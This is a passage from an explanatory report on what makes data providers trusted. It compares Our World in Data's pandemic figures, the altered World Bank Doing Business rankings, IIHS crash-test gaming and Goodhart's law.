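It soon became a daily job. Some governments published files that a program could download, but others announced their numbers in press conferences, which staff had to watch. Several health ministries in poorer countries posted figures as images on Facebook, probably because their own websites were too unstable. Mathieu told Hear This Idea that he often pointed his phone's translation app at the computer screen to check that he was copying the right number.

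The hardest term to define was "fully vaccinated." Most vaccines required two doses, but some required one. If a country reported a million first doses without a breakdown by vaccine, nobody could tell how many of those people were already fully vaccinated. The team spent weeks asking governments for the missing detail. Our World in Data's *Our COVID vaccination dataset is published in Nature Human Behaviour* (2021) lists the measures the team settled on, including doses given, daily vaccinations, first and second doses, and rates adjusted for population.

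Some governments replied vaguely or not at all. Mathieu suspected that a few had counted people twice or were presenting rough estimates as exact counts. He thought these errors amounted to a few percentage points and doubted that any country had invented a successful campaign, but neither he nor anyone who used the data could prove it.

### How governments and newspapers came to use the data

For several months, Our World in Data's dataset was the only worldwide source on COVID-19 vaccinations. It covered 210 countries and territories, and the WHO, the *New York Times*, the BBC and the *Guardian* all used it. Governments that had just started vaccinating wrote to ask the team to add them. In return, the team asked for a spreadsheet, or at least the names of the vaccines, and a few governments invited them to meetings about how to publish the data. Because countries wanted to appear on its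 chart, a charity with no official power could briefly set reporting standards.

The comparisons also put pressure on governments. Mathieu recalled that France had vaccinated about 80 people after four days, while Germany had vaccinated several thousand. The French government faced days of mockery, and Mathieu thinks this made it vaccinate faster. In Hungary, according to Mathieu, officials relied on the site's figures to apply a rule that allowed a vaccine once people somewhere in the world had received a million doses of it.

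Both sides in American politics used the charts too. Donald Trump held one up in the Oval Office in May 2020, and Joe Biden posted an animated one that July. Roser has said he was mostly scared when Trump first cited the site, because he thought it would become a source for only one side. Both politicians were drawing on the same data, though politicians can pick whichever charts suit them.

Not all readers accepted that the site was neutral. When it published death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, some concluded that its funders controlled it. Others mistook ordinary delays for bias. Roser described emails accusing the site of an agenda against Malta because the country's weekend figures were late.

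### Why official bodies left the gap

The WHO had far more authority and a much larger staff than Our World in Data, a website based in Oxford. Roser's explanation is that many institutions think their job is finished once they have released the data in some form. They don't consider that another institution will need it as an input, so they publish a PDF or an image that somebody else has to retype. Some funders made the same mistake, asking Roser why he needed money to build charting software when he could just use Excel.

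Mathieu blames incentives as well. A health ministry official can show a minister an attractive dashboard, while a plain data file looks like unfinished work, even though the file is what everyone else needs. The WHO's reporting system also did not suit a pandemic. It asked countries to fill in a four-page form for each patient, as it does for any new outbreak. That is useful for the first few hundred cases but impossible at 100,000 a day, and countries had no simpler system for sending totals.

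Mathieu says the WHO published no vaccination data for about six months and later took another six months to add a column for booster shots. He was a competitor, and the WHO had many other duties in those months. But the United States had the same gap, and a group of journalists and volunteers there spent a year adding up test results from the states because no federal agency was publishing a usable total.

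Our World in Data could move quickly partly because it had funding that wasn't tied to a particular subject. Mathieu and colleagues write that dedicated funding for the COVID-19 work arrived much later. The team's success may have weakened the case for a common data format. Mathieu noticed that governments had little reason to agree on one once they knew that somebody in Oxford or Paris would sort out their data anyway.

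### When the source charges, or stops

The pandemic data existed somewhere, even if only in a tweet. For most topics, a compiler cannot find the numbers itself, so it depends on what others collect and what they let it publish.

Energy data is an example of the second problem. The International Energy Agency, which gets much of its money from its member governments, has long sold its most detailed statistics. In 2021 Ritchie and Roser publicly urged those governments to make the data free, arguing that taxpayers had already funded it and that researchers needed it to work on climate change. But the agency relied on the sales for part of its budget. The same conflict could affect Our World in Data directly, since Global Change Data Lab lists among its risks that a data provider might sue over lost licensing revenue.

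A source can also disappear. The Demographic and Health Surveys, paid for mostly with American money, have interviewed households in poorer countries since the 1980s about births, child deaths, nutrition and vaccination. Many of these countries do not register every birth and death, so the surveys are often the best evidence. In February 2025 the US government stopped funding them as part of its cuts to foreign aid. The Gates Foundation later provided interim money to finish some of the surveys already under way.

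UN agencies estimate child mortality by fitting a curve through surveys and other records, and they can extend the curve for years after the last survey. Readers would still see a line on the chart that reaches the present, even as the evidence behind it gets older. The Federation of American Scientists has a similar problem with British warheads, but a compiler like Our World in Data is further from the evidence and has fewer ways to notice that something has changed. The rescue also leaves one foundation paying for part of the data collection and much of the publishing.

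### Choosing a chart is a judgment

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a set of Roser's charts on Twitter. One showed the share of people living in extreme poverty falling from 94% in 1820 to 10% in 2015. The anthropologist Jason Hickel objected in the *Guardian* that proper survey data went back only to 1981. Earlier figures relied on estimates of GDP, which Hickel thought left out the land and other shared resources that people lost under colonial rule. He also thought the poverty line of $1.90 a day was far too low. At $7.40 a day, he wrote, the number of people in poverty had risen since 1981, to 4.2 billion.

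Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell replied that the historical estimates are meant to include food that people grow for themselves and other things they don't buy. They also pointed out that the share of people in poverty had fallen at higher poverty lines too. This is compatible with Hickel's figure, which counted people, because the world's population grew by more than half over the same period.

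Hickel was right that the early part of the line is less certain than the later part. The 94% figure for 1820 looks as precise as one from a modern survey but depends on many more assumptions. That doesn't make the long decline an illusion. Neither Roser's chart nor Hickel's number is false, but someone who saw only the chart would come away more hopeful than someone who saw only the number.

Roser has been open about why he prefers the long view. He started the project because he wanted people to know that progress was possible, and the site's stated mission is to help make more of it. Readers can change the countries and measures on many charts, but the site still decides what they see first. Global Change Data Lab now plans to do more of this choosing. It says it will concentrate on "curation" instead of expanding its library, to help readers understand the most important trends.

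Leaving a subject out is also a judgment. Worldwide data on mental illness is poor, but Our World in Data published it. Roser has described the choice as one between publishing weak numbers and letting a very common problem go unreported.

### Donors and advocacy

Large donors can influence this selection without changing any figures. The Gates Foundation's current grant emphasizes health and development, and the Wellcome Trust's covers mental health, infectious disease and the effects of climate change. A subject that no foundation cares about may get fewer charts. Some donors also use the data themselves. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, gave the site a grant partly because it found the data helpful in its own work (GiveWell, 2024). Changing the figures would be much riskier, since anyone could compare a chart on malaria deaths with the WHO's original data.

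InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, calls Our World in Data "left-of-center" and lists the Gates Foundation and the British health department among its funders. The charity behind Our World in Data received government grants in 2020 and 2021, but the Charity Commission's records show none for the following three years. People on the right still use the data. In 2025 the site's figures appeared in a US Department of Energy report by five researchers who doubt much of the mainstream view of climate risk. They also appeared that year in a UN Environment Programme report on climate lawsuits.

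The site does take policy positions on access to data. In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), three of its staff argue that AI companies should have to publish how much computing power they use. The site now republishes Epoch AI's estimates of this figure. A company that opposes new reporting rules might not consider this position neutral. But the site is asking for figures that could prove its own charts wrong, as the Federation of American Scientists does when it asks for warhead totals.

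## Two contrasting cases: the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and insurers' crash tests

The organizations described so far are all widely trusted, so we can't tell from them alone what causes trust. Most of them publish their methods, for example, but a provider that nobody trusts might do the same. Comparing them with a failure helps show which features matter. The World Bank's Doing Business report had a published formula, about 60 staff and consultants, and the attention of governments around the world, but the Bank had to end it in 2021 after employees admitted altering the data.

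The earlier cases also don't include products that their makers can adapt to a test. Global temperatures don't depend on how modelers project them, and Russia doesn't design its arsenal around the Nuclear Notebook's estimates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has run crash tests since 1995, and carmakers design cars with those tests in mind, much as AI developers can train models with benchmarks in mind.

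### How Doing Business scored a country

Doing Business ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized local firm. The Bank sent questionnaires to more than 15,000 lawyers, accountants, officials and other local experts, who described what an imaginary company would face if it obeyed every rule. For the tax questions, the company had 60 employees and made ceramic flower pots. Using the same company in every economy made the answers easier to compare.

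Six outside economists reviewed the method for the Bank. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, explain that it turned each of 41 measures into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

Suppose registering a company takes 110 days in the slowest country and 10 in the fastest. A country where it takes 30 days is 80 days faster than the slowest, out of a possible 100, so it scores 80. The Bank averaged the scores within each of ten topics, averaged the ten topic scores, and ranked countries by the result.

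Anyone could follow this arithmetic, but it depended on debatable choices. Every topic counted equally, for no particular reason. Lower taxes raised a country's score until they fell to 26.1% of profits, although governments need revenue to pay for the roads and courts that businesses use.

The imaginary company was also a problem. Alfaro and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett that compared Doing Business with the Bank's own surveys of real firms. Across countries, the time Doing Business gave for starting a business had almost no correlation with the time in the surveys. A government could therefore improve its score by changing the rules on paper, even if firms noticed no difference.

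### Why governments managed their rank

The Bank wanted governments to compete for a better rank, and they did. The ranking made the front pages of financial newspapers and came up in national elections. Many people took it as a guide for foreign investors, though it covered only domestic firms. The Bank's evaluators counted 681 projects, worth $15.5 billion, that used Doing Business to justify lending, set goals or measure progress.

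Some governments responded with useful reforms. According to Alfaro and colleagues, others reportedly changed minor technical rules to raise their rank with little effort, or pressured the people supplying the data. Bank staff named several countries where they believed officials had told the local experts how to answer. This was feasible because each topic had only about seven experts per country on average, and in 14% of cases only one or two.

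Small changes in a score could also move a country several places in the ranking, because many countries had similar scores. The tax topic had four equally weighted parts, so raising one by 40 points added 10 points to the topic score and one point to the country's total. In the 2018 report, less than a point separated 78th place from 85th.

In 2013 a review panel advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking. The Bank refused, partly because the ranking attracted so much interest. The Bank also sold some middle- and high-income countries advice on how to improve the scores it gave them.

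### The altered figures

Members of the Doing Business team told their managers in June 2020 that data had been altered. The Bank paused the report that August and announced corrections for four countries in December (World Bank, 2020). Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* gives the countries' ranks before and after the corrections.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank | Other effect of the correction |
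|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 | Score fell from 65.3 to 64.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 | No longer the most improved economy |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 | Score fell slightly |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 | Joined the ten most improved |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how China's rank changed in the last weeks before publication.

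In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China was an important participant in the negotiations. Chinese officials had complained for months that their rank of 78 did not reflect their reforms. In October the draft of the new report put China at 85, because similar countries had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team how adding data from Hong Kong, which ranked fifth, would change China's rank. It would have raised China to 70.

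Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons and asked for another solution. The team considered using only the higher of the Beijing and Shanghai scores instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. A few team leaders then looked for individual answers that they could plausibly change without affecting other countries. For example, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans and changed one figure each in the topics on starting a business and paying taxes. The changes returned China to 78th place.

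The changes in the 2020 edition had different motives. According to the investigators, Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who oversaw it by then, wanted to remove Jordan from the top of the list of improvers. A staff member checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia had bought a lot of advice from the Bank, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that its results would improve. The United Arab Emirates' score changed only because its tax system was similar to Saudi Arabia's.

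Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the local experts. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he ordered it to leave out three of them. Azerbaijan's money and votes at the Bank don't explain this decision, since it hurt the country. The larger problem was that no written rule prevented one manager from overruling the data.

The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, shows that the existing checks helped little. Of the 15 staff interviewed, nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done it. The team made 112 changes to the three editions from 2018 to 2020 after circulating drafts within the Bank. None had documented approval from senior managers, and nine, the manipulated figures, also lacked an adequate written reason. Several of those nine had still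 passed the team's three-stage review, which offered little protection when the pressure came from above the reviewers.

Outsiders had almost no chance of catching the changes, because the Bank published its scoring formula but not its questionnaires or the experts' individual answers. A reader could repeat the averaging and get 78 for China without learning that somebody had changed the inputs. The false rank stood for more than two and a half years, until the staff came forward. Many had feared retaliation from Djankov and waited until he had left the Bank.

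SIPRI also depends on a government that appears in its data, Sweden's, but its sources are open, and Sweden would gain little from a slightly different figure. A better rank in Doing Business, however, could help a government win investors and votes, so the Bank's members had a reason to want one, and the Bank had a reason to please them.

### The officials' replies

The three people at the center of the investigation disputed much of it. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role, in a statement that the IMF (2021) published the day they came out. Reuters' *'Not true': IMF chief Georgieva denies pro-China pressure on World Bank report* quotes her telling IMF staff that she had never pressured anyone to manipulate data. Reuters also reported that she later rejected any link between China's rank and the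 capital increase, and said she had been told she was not a subject of the investigation.

NDTV's *IMF Chief Accuses Former World Bank President's Office Of Manipulation* reports that Georgieva also blamed Kim's office and said she had stepped in to block the use of Hong Kong's data. The investigators agree that she blocked it, but they and Georgieva disagree about what she did next. By their account, she put Djankov in charge of finishing the report, thanked a senior manager afterwards for doing his "bit for multilateralism", and collected a printed copy from another manager's home.

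Kim told the investigators that his aides may have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered illegitimate changes. Djankov denied any role in the 2018 edition and said he did not remember an email in which he approved its publication. Georgieva also denied asking Djankov to get involved. The investigators believed the staff because emails and building-access records supported the staff's account. Djankov said that leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms was the correct decision.

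The IMF's board kept Georgieva in her post after a review that did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, according to Fortune's *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (2021). Her personal responsibility is therefore in dispute, but China's rank of 78 is still unreliable, because the Bank had already established in its own reviews that the data was wrong.

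The investigators also said that their findings did not imply any improper conduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often took a legitimate interest in their country's rank. If that is right, the Bank's staff changed the data without any threat or bribe. They knew that China was unhappy and that the Bank needed its support. An organization that ranks countries is exposed to this kind of pressure when those countries also fund or govern it.

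### The end of the ranking and the start of Business Ready

On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it would discontinue Doing Business and develop a new approach. The outside economists had finished their review two weeks earlier. They wanted the Bank to keep collecting the data but drop the overall score and ranking, stop selling advice on how to raise scores, and publish the experts' answers without names. They also recommended a permanent outside board that would reproduce the results before each publication.

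The successor, Business Ready, adopted several of these ideas. The Bank published the first edition, covering 50 economies, in October 2024. Business Ready launched without an overall country ranking, and scores countries separately on their regulations, their public services and how well both work in practice. It combines experts' answers with surveys of real firms. A public manual sets out how staff must handle data, and the Bank publishes detailed data that outsiders can use to recalculate the scores.

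Business Ready drops the overall ranking, which removes the most tempting target for interference, though a newspaper can still average the scores and publish its own ranking. Alfaro and colleagues expected this and thought it an improvement, since the Bank and its clients would probably give an outsider's ranking less weight. Publishing the data is a stronger safeguard, because a late change is riskier when outsiders can examine the inputs. Both changes make interference harder, but the reasons for it remain, because member countries still own the Bank and some of the countries it scores still pay it for advice on other subjects.

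### How insurers test cars

IIHS doesn't have this conflict of interest. According to IIHS's *Member groups*, auto insurers and insurance associations provide all of its funding. Insurers pay many of the costs of a crash, so they gain when any company's cars protect people better, and they have little reason to want a Toyota to score better than a Honda. They may care more about the injuries that cost them most, which could influence which tests IIHS chooses.

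IIHS also buys each car it tests, as PropertyCasualty360's *Crash test* (2017) reports. This prevents carmakers from supplying an unusually well-built or specially prepared car, though they can still design the whole model around the test.

In the small-overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier covers only the outer 25% of the car's front on the driver's side, as if the corner had hit a tree or a pole. According to *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the rating is based on how well the space around the driver holds its shape, the forces on a dummy in the driver's seat, and how the dummy moves against the belts and airbags. IIHS then grades the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

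IIHS added this test because an older one had become too easy. By 2016, no car had earned less than a good rating on the older test in more than four years. In that test, the barrier covers 40% of the car's front, enough to engage the main structure that absorbs a crash. The new test hits the outer corner, which bypasses most of that structure, so it could again separate better cars from worse ones.

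Carmakers responded quickly. Thirteen of them had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those models earned a good rating afterwards.

### The side that nobody tested

IIHS then checked whether passengers had gained as much as drivers. It ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one of the seven would have earned a good rating on the passenger side.

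| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. On the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, the two sides of each model looked different. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but their passenger's sides were also much weaker. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal only on the driver's side.

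One-sided strengthening didn't cause every lower grade. The Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The steering column and pedals can also brace the driver's side of any car. So the evidence for one-sided strengthening covers four of the seven models, and we can't tell from seven small SUVs how common the practice was among all cars.

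Another comparison supports the view that carmakers were responding to the tests. Engineers ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left already run that test on the other side of the car, so a company selling worldwide has to protect both sides, whereas only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. The comparison is imperfect because the older test is easier and includes only two models here, but the RAV4 was safe on both sides in the test that carmakers faced worldwide.

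The carmakers had not necessarily been dishonest. Every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger, and David Zuby, the chief research officer at IIHS, said the institute had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Drivers were safer as a result, but a buyer who assumed the good rating applied to the whole car would have been wrong about how well it protected the front passenger.

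### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in the economy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure usually captures only part of what people care about, and it works as long as that part rises and falls with the rest. Suppose a car's protection scores 40 out of 100 on each side. Testing only the driver's side then gives the right score for the whole car. If the maker strengthens only that side and raises its score to 90, the average for both sides is 65. The car has improved half as much as the test suggests, and the result no longer indicates the passenger's risk.

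In other cases only the score improves. A government could rise in Doing Business by shortening a procedure on paper while firms waited as long as before. Strathern's wording fits this case well, but it is too strong for the crash test, which still measured the driver's protection correctly. The change to China's data was a different problem, because the people producing the measure falsified it. Better test design can reduce the first two problems, but preventing falsification requires independence and open data.

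A fixed test therefore measures preparation for the test as well as safety. How well it measures safety depends partly on cost. The test will remain a good guide to safety if the cheapest way to pass is to make the whole car stronger, but some companies will strengthen just one corner if that's cheaper.

One remedy is to test something that companies have not prepared for, as IIHS did in 2016. Another is to make the new test permanent. IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, with a second dummy in the passenger seat. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), none of the midsize cars in the first group rated marginal or poor for structure on that side. Their makers may have responded to the previous year's warning or built both sides alike from the start. The main remaining weakness was in the airbags and seat belts.

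Changing a test makes results harder to compare over time. Doing Business revised its tax topic nine times, and in 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, complained publicly that changes in method were moving countries up and down the ranking when their policies had not changed. IIHS avoids much of this problem by giving each test its own rating. When it added a test of the passenger's side, a car's earlier rating for the driver's side kept the same meaning.

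## What made the earlier providers trusted

Calling a data provider trusted can mean that people use its numbers, that they believe them, or that the numbers are right. These usually occur together, but governments and investors relied on Doing Business while some of its figures were false, and many American conservatives distrust climate scientists whose projections have mostly been accurate. Anyone explaining why a provider was trusted therefore has to specify which meaning they are using.

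### Used, believed and right

Use is the easiest sign of trust to measure. By Global Change Data Lab's count, more than 8,300 academic publications and around 8,000 news articles cited Our World in Data in 2025. That year's Economic Report of the President in the United States also cited it. Critics can provide evidence of use too. In *How Many Nuclear Weapons Does Russia Have?*, Schneider (2023) objects that people all over the world cite the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) figures as if they were authoritative. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that wants a stronger nuclear deterrent, published the paper.

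But people can cite a number without believing it. Two negotiators might settle on SIPRI's figure because each expects the other to accept it, even if both think it's too low. Surveys are better evidence of belief. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, based on 71,922 respondents, reports that most respondents in most of those countries trusted scientists. According to Scimex's *Most people trust climate scientists less than other scientists but not everywhere*, trust in climate scientists is generally lower. Both results concern scientists as a group, so they don't show whether a finance minister believes SIPRI's estimate of Chinese military spending.

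Checking whether a number is right means comparing it with the outcome. The best evidence from such comparisons is for FAS's estimates of the American nuclear stockpile and climate models' projections of global temperature. No outsider can check SIPRI's estimate of China's nuclear arsenal this way, because none knows the true figure.

An early check on estimates of the Soviet arsenal suggested a large error. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said the arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. If Mikhailov was right, the usual estimate was 27% too low. The article doesn't say whose estimate it was, so we can't attribute the error to the Nuclear Notebook, and Mikhailov's figure was not an audited count. Still, it suggests that people had accepted an estimate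 of a secretive country's arsenal that was off by many times more than FAS's recent estimates of the American stockpile.

### How numbers gain authority without being accurate

Research on international rankings shows that a number can become authoritative without anyone first proving it accurate. In *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012) looked at how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* covered four indicators, including Doing Business. In the first year or two, journalists debated the indicator itself. A few years later, they mostly reported its scores as facts about a country and hardly mentioned the source of the data. Three publications are a small sample.

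Davis and colleagues explain part of this trust with an older idea called uncertainty absorption. The staff who collect data know which entries are guesses, but they pass their conclusions to managers without most of the doubts, so a number looks more certain the further it gets from the people who produced it. Someone who reads in a newspaper that China spent $336 billion on its military won't learn that SIPRI counted 90% of certain research funds as military.

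*The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) argues that these indicators gain influence by framing an issue, by extending the authority of whoever publishes them, and above all by repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputations. World Bank staff, including Simeon Djankov, made a similar point about comparison in 2005, writing that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." All three mechanisms could work even if the numbers were inaccurate.

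They were right about that. The following year King Abdullah said he wanted Saudi Arabia in the top ten by 2010. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, staked some of his own credibility on reaching the top 50, according to Ideas for India's *Doing Business in India*. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments chose reforms strategically to raise their rank. Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment that separated the effect of the rank from the effect of a country's actual regulations, and found that the ranking changed how professional investors judged investment opportunities. Their paper warned, before the Bank had corrected China's altered rank, that the ranking might not accurately reflect good regulation.

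A bad rating can even look accurate when checked later. In *The Power and Influence of Rating Agencies with Insights into Their Misuse*, Basu and Sun (2022) built a model in which a rating gives investors a focal point, an obvious choice that each expects the others to make. Suppose two countries have equally good rules, but a factory does better where other companies also invest. If every investor expects the rest to follow the ranking, they will all choose the higher-ranked country, which will then grow faster. The ranking will look like a good forecast even if it was arbitrary. Warhead counts and temperature projections are much less open to this problem, since publishing an estimate of an arsenal doesn't add warheads to it.

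### Funding and advocacy

Independent funding is probably the most popular explanation for why such providers are trusted, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) fits it best. Insurers fund it entirely, so no carmaker can threaten its budget. SIPRI counts against this explanation because its largest funder, Sweden, also appears in its data. The IPCC also counts against it because it depends on voluntary contributions. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) warns that these donors may influence the IPCC's priorities or timetable.

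But the contrast between Sweden and the World Bank's members suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether the funder wants a particular answer and has some power over the people who produce it.

Our World in Data is the best example of a provider that earned trust by staying out of advocacy. The charity that runs it must be politically neutral, and both Trump and Biden used its charts. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a counterexample, because it campaigns for smaller nuclear arsenals and people who disagree with it still use its warhead counts.

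FAS's advocacy makes some people trust it less. Schneider points out that Hans Kristensen, who leads the count, has favored cutting the American arsenal to 500 weapons, and suspects that low estimates for Russia serve that aim. Schneider thought Russia's arsenal might be twice the size of the American, British and French arsenals combined. Admiral Correll's 2026 figure of about 4,600 Russian warheads is only about 9% more than the three allies' combined stockpiles, but it led Kristensen and colleagues to raise their own estimate. If Correll is right, FAS's estimate was too low, as Schneider suspected, but by far less than Schneider suggested.

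Experiments on whether advocacy reduces trust have had mixed results. *The Science of Science Advocacy*, in The Scientist, describes one in which most of 1,235 Americans did not find a fictitious climate scientist less credible after the scientist called for specific policies. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* summarizes three later experiments with 6,281 participants, in which people who read scientific journals' endorsements of presidential candidates reported lower trust in science than people who read a neutral description of the journals.

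FAS campaigns on policy, which may damage trust less than backing a candidate does. But *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a study in which calls for changes in policy or personal behavior also lowered trust in climate scientists. These experiments measured how members of the public reacted to a short text, so officials and analysts who have used the Nuclear Notebook for years may react differently.

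### Open sources and published methods

SIPRI's spending data are strong evidence for open sources. Doing Business shows that a published method isn't enough if outsiders can't see the inputs.

FAS is a harder case, because some of its evidence comes from private conversations with officials. Schneider's claim that its Russian numbers are largely undocumented seems too strong, since Schneider traced most of the assumed warheads per missile to old treaty declarations and argued that newer missiles can carry more. Outside critics could not have examined China's score in Doing Business this way.

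Davis and colleagues note that users may not look into the underlying detail even when a publisher provides it. Publishing it is useful mostly because a few people do, such as the inquiry team that rebuilt the East Anglia temperature record.

### Track records, long series and gaps

The release of the American stockpile figure in 2010 greatly helped FAS's reputation, but it can't explain why people first trusted the Notebook, which had already been running for 23 years. Similarly, governments had been approving IPCC summaries for about three decades when Hausfather and colleagues scored the old temperature projections.

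Providers don't always lose much trust when they fail, either. Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, in *Trust in Scientists*, reports no meaningful change in Americans' trust in environmental scientists, despite the stolen emails and the IPCC's errors. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that some Americans lost trust, which seems to conflict with this result. Both could be true if the loss was mainly among conservatives and too small to change the national average much.

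SIPRI's military spending data, which go back to 1949, suggest that consistency over decades builds trust. But the World Health Organization and major newspapers were using Our World in Data's vaccination figures within months of their release, which suggests that trust doesn't require decades. A long record can also make bad data seem more credible. The World Bank had been ranking countries for about 15 years when its staff reported the altered data.

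The vaccination figures fit another explanation better: no official body was publishing any. In a foreword to Schneider's paper, Robert Joseph makes the same point as a criticism of FAS, whose numbers he thinks seem authentic only because so many people repeat them and the US government says so little. But SIPRI's arms-trade data became the standard source even though official figures existed. Filling a gap can get a number used quickly, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the number.

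### Government involvement

The IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line, is the main evidence that involving governments builds trust. But FAS and IIHS are trusted without government approval of their work.

*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines how governments use this influence at an earlier stage, when they comment on drafts. Governments sent 4,954 comments on a draft of the IPCC's 2022 summary on cutting emissions. Crippa and Bayer analyzed 3,646 of them and found that IPCC authors incorporated 31%. The rate was 37% for the United States and Germany, and 43% for Australia. IPCC authors were more likely to accept a comment if they worked in the country that sent it.

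Crippa and Bayer don't think governments pressure the authors directly, because authors employed by governments showed no such favoritism. They suspect career incentives instead, such as the hope of research funding or a national appointment. But when they surveyed IPCC authors and asked them to judge comments from randomly assigned countries, the authors didn't favor their own. The pattern in real comments could therefore have another cause. For example, authors may find comments from their own country easier to accept because the officials who wrote them rely on the same research.

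Accepting a comment doesn't necessarily make a summary worse. The United States asked why solar power had a smaller share of the electricity market than wind when global capacity was about the same for both. The authors rewrote a caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity from the same capacity. Still, only 10% of the authors in the survey called the summaries purely scientific.

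A scientific panel can involve governments without giving them this much control. Velasco and colleagues describe the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose 31 member states each nominate independent experts. The committee evaluates the evidence and leaves safety standards to other bodies. It was founded in 1955, before line-by-line approval began with the IPCC, and Velasco and colleagues believe it has kept its scientific authority for nearly seven decades.

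### The six cases compared

The table gives a rough judgment for each case. It lists published methods separately from inputs that outsiders can check, because Doing Business published its methods but outsiders could not check its inputs.

| Explanation | SIPRI | FAS | IPCC and CMIP | Our World in Data | Doing Business | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders have no stake in the figures | Mostly | Partly | No | Mostly | No | Mostly |
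| Avoids policy advocacy | Mostly | No | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Published method | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders can check the inputs | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did well in later checks | Little evidence | Yes, for the US stockpile | Mostly | Yes, for copying | No | Partly |
| Consistent over decades | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| Filled a gap left by official bodies | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, in the pandemic | No | Partly |
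| Governments take part | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

These comparisons can't prove much, because there are only six cases and all of them were chosen for being famous. An obscure institute might have open sources, independent funding and a long record, and still have no readers. Nobody has compared two providers that differ in just one respect. SIPRI and FAS also share the team that counts warheads, so they are not entirely separate cases.

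### Which conditions matter

The other providers seem to meet two conditions that Doing Business did not. The more important is that outsiders can discover a wrong number. People can look up the budgets behind SIPRI's figures, compare an Our World in Data chart with its source, repeat a crash test, or compare climate projections with later warming. FAS's estimates are the hardest to check, because most nuclear-armed states have never released a total warhead count.

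The other condition is that people who want a particular number have little power over those who produce it. The IPCC's member governments can influence its reports, but they want different things and can block one another's changes. Other governments didn't resist China's complaints to the Bank in the same way, because they didn't know that anyone was changing China's score.

We have only one failure to go on, so we can't be sure both conditions are necessary. The outside check looks more important because it would have made the Bank's altered figures easier to catch, whatever the motive for altering them.

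The other factors seem helpful but not essential to earning trust. Avoiding advocacy gives critics less to attack, and rivals can't easily replace a long data series. Government approval matters most when governments use the data, as in climate negotiations.

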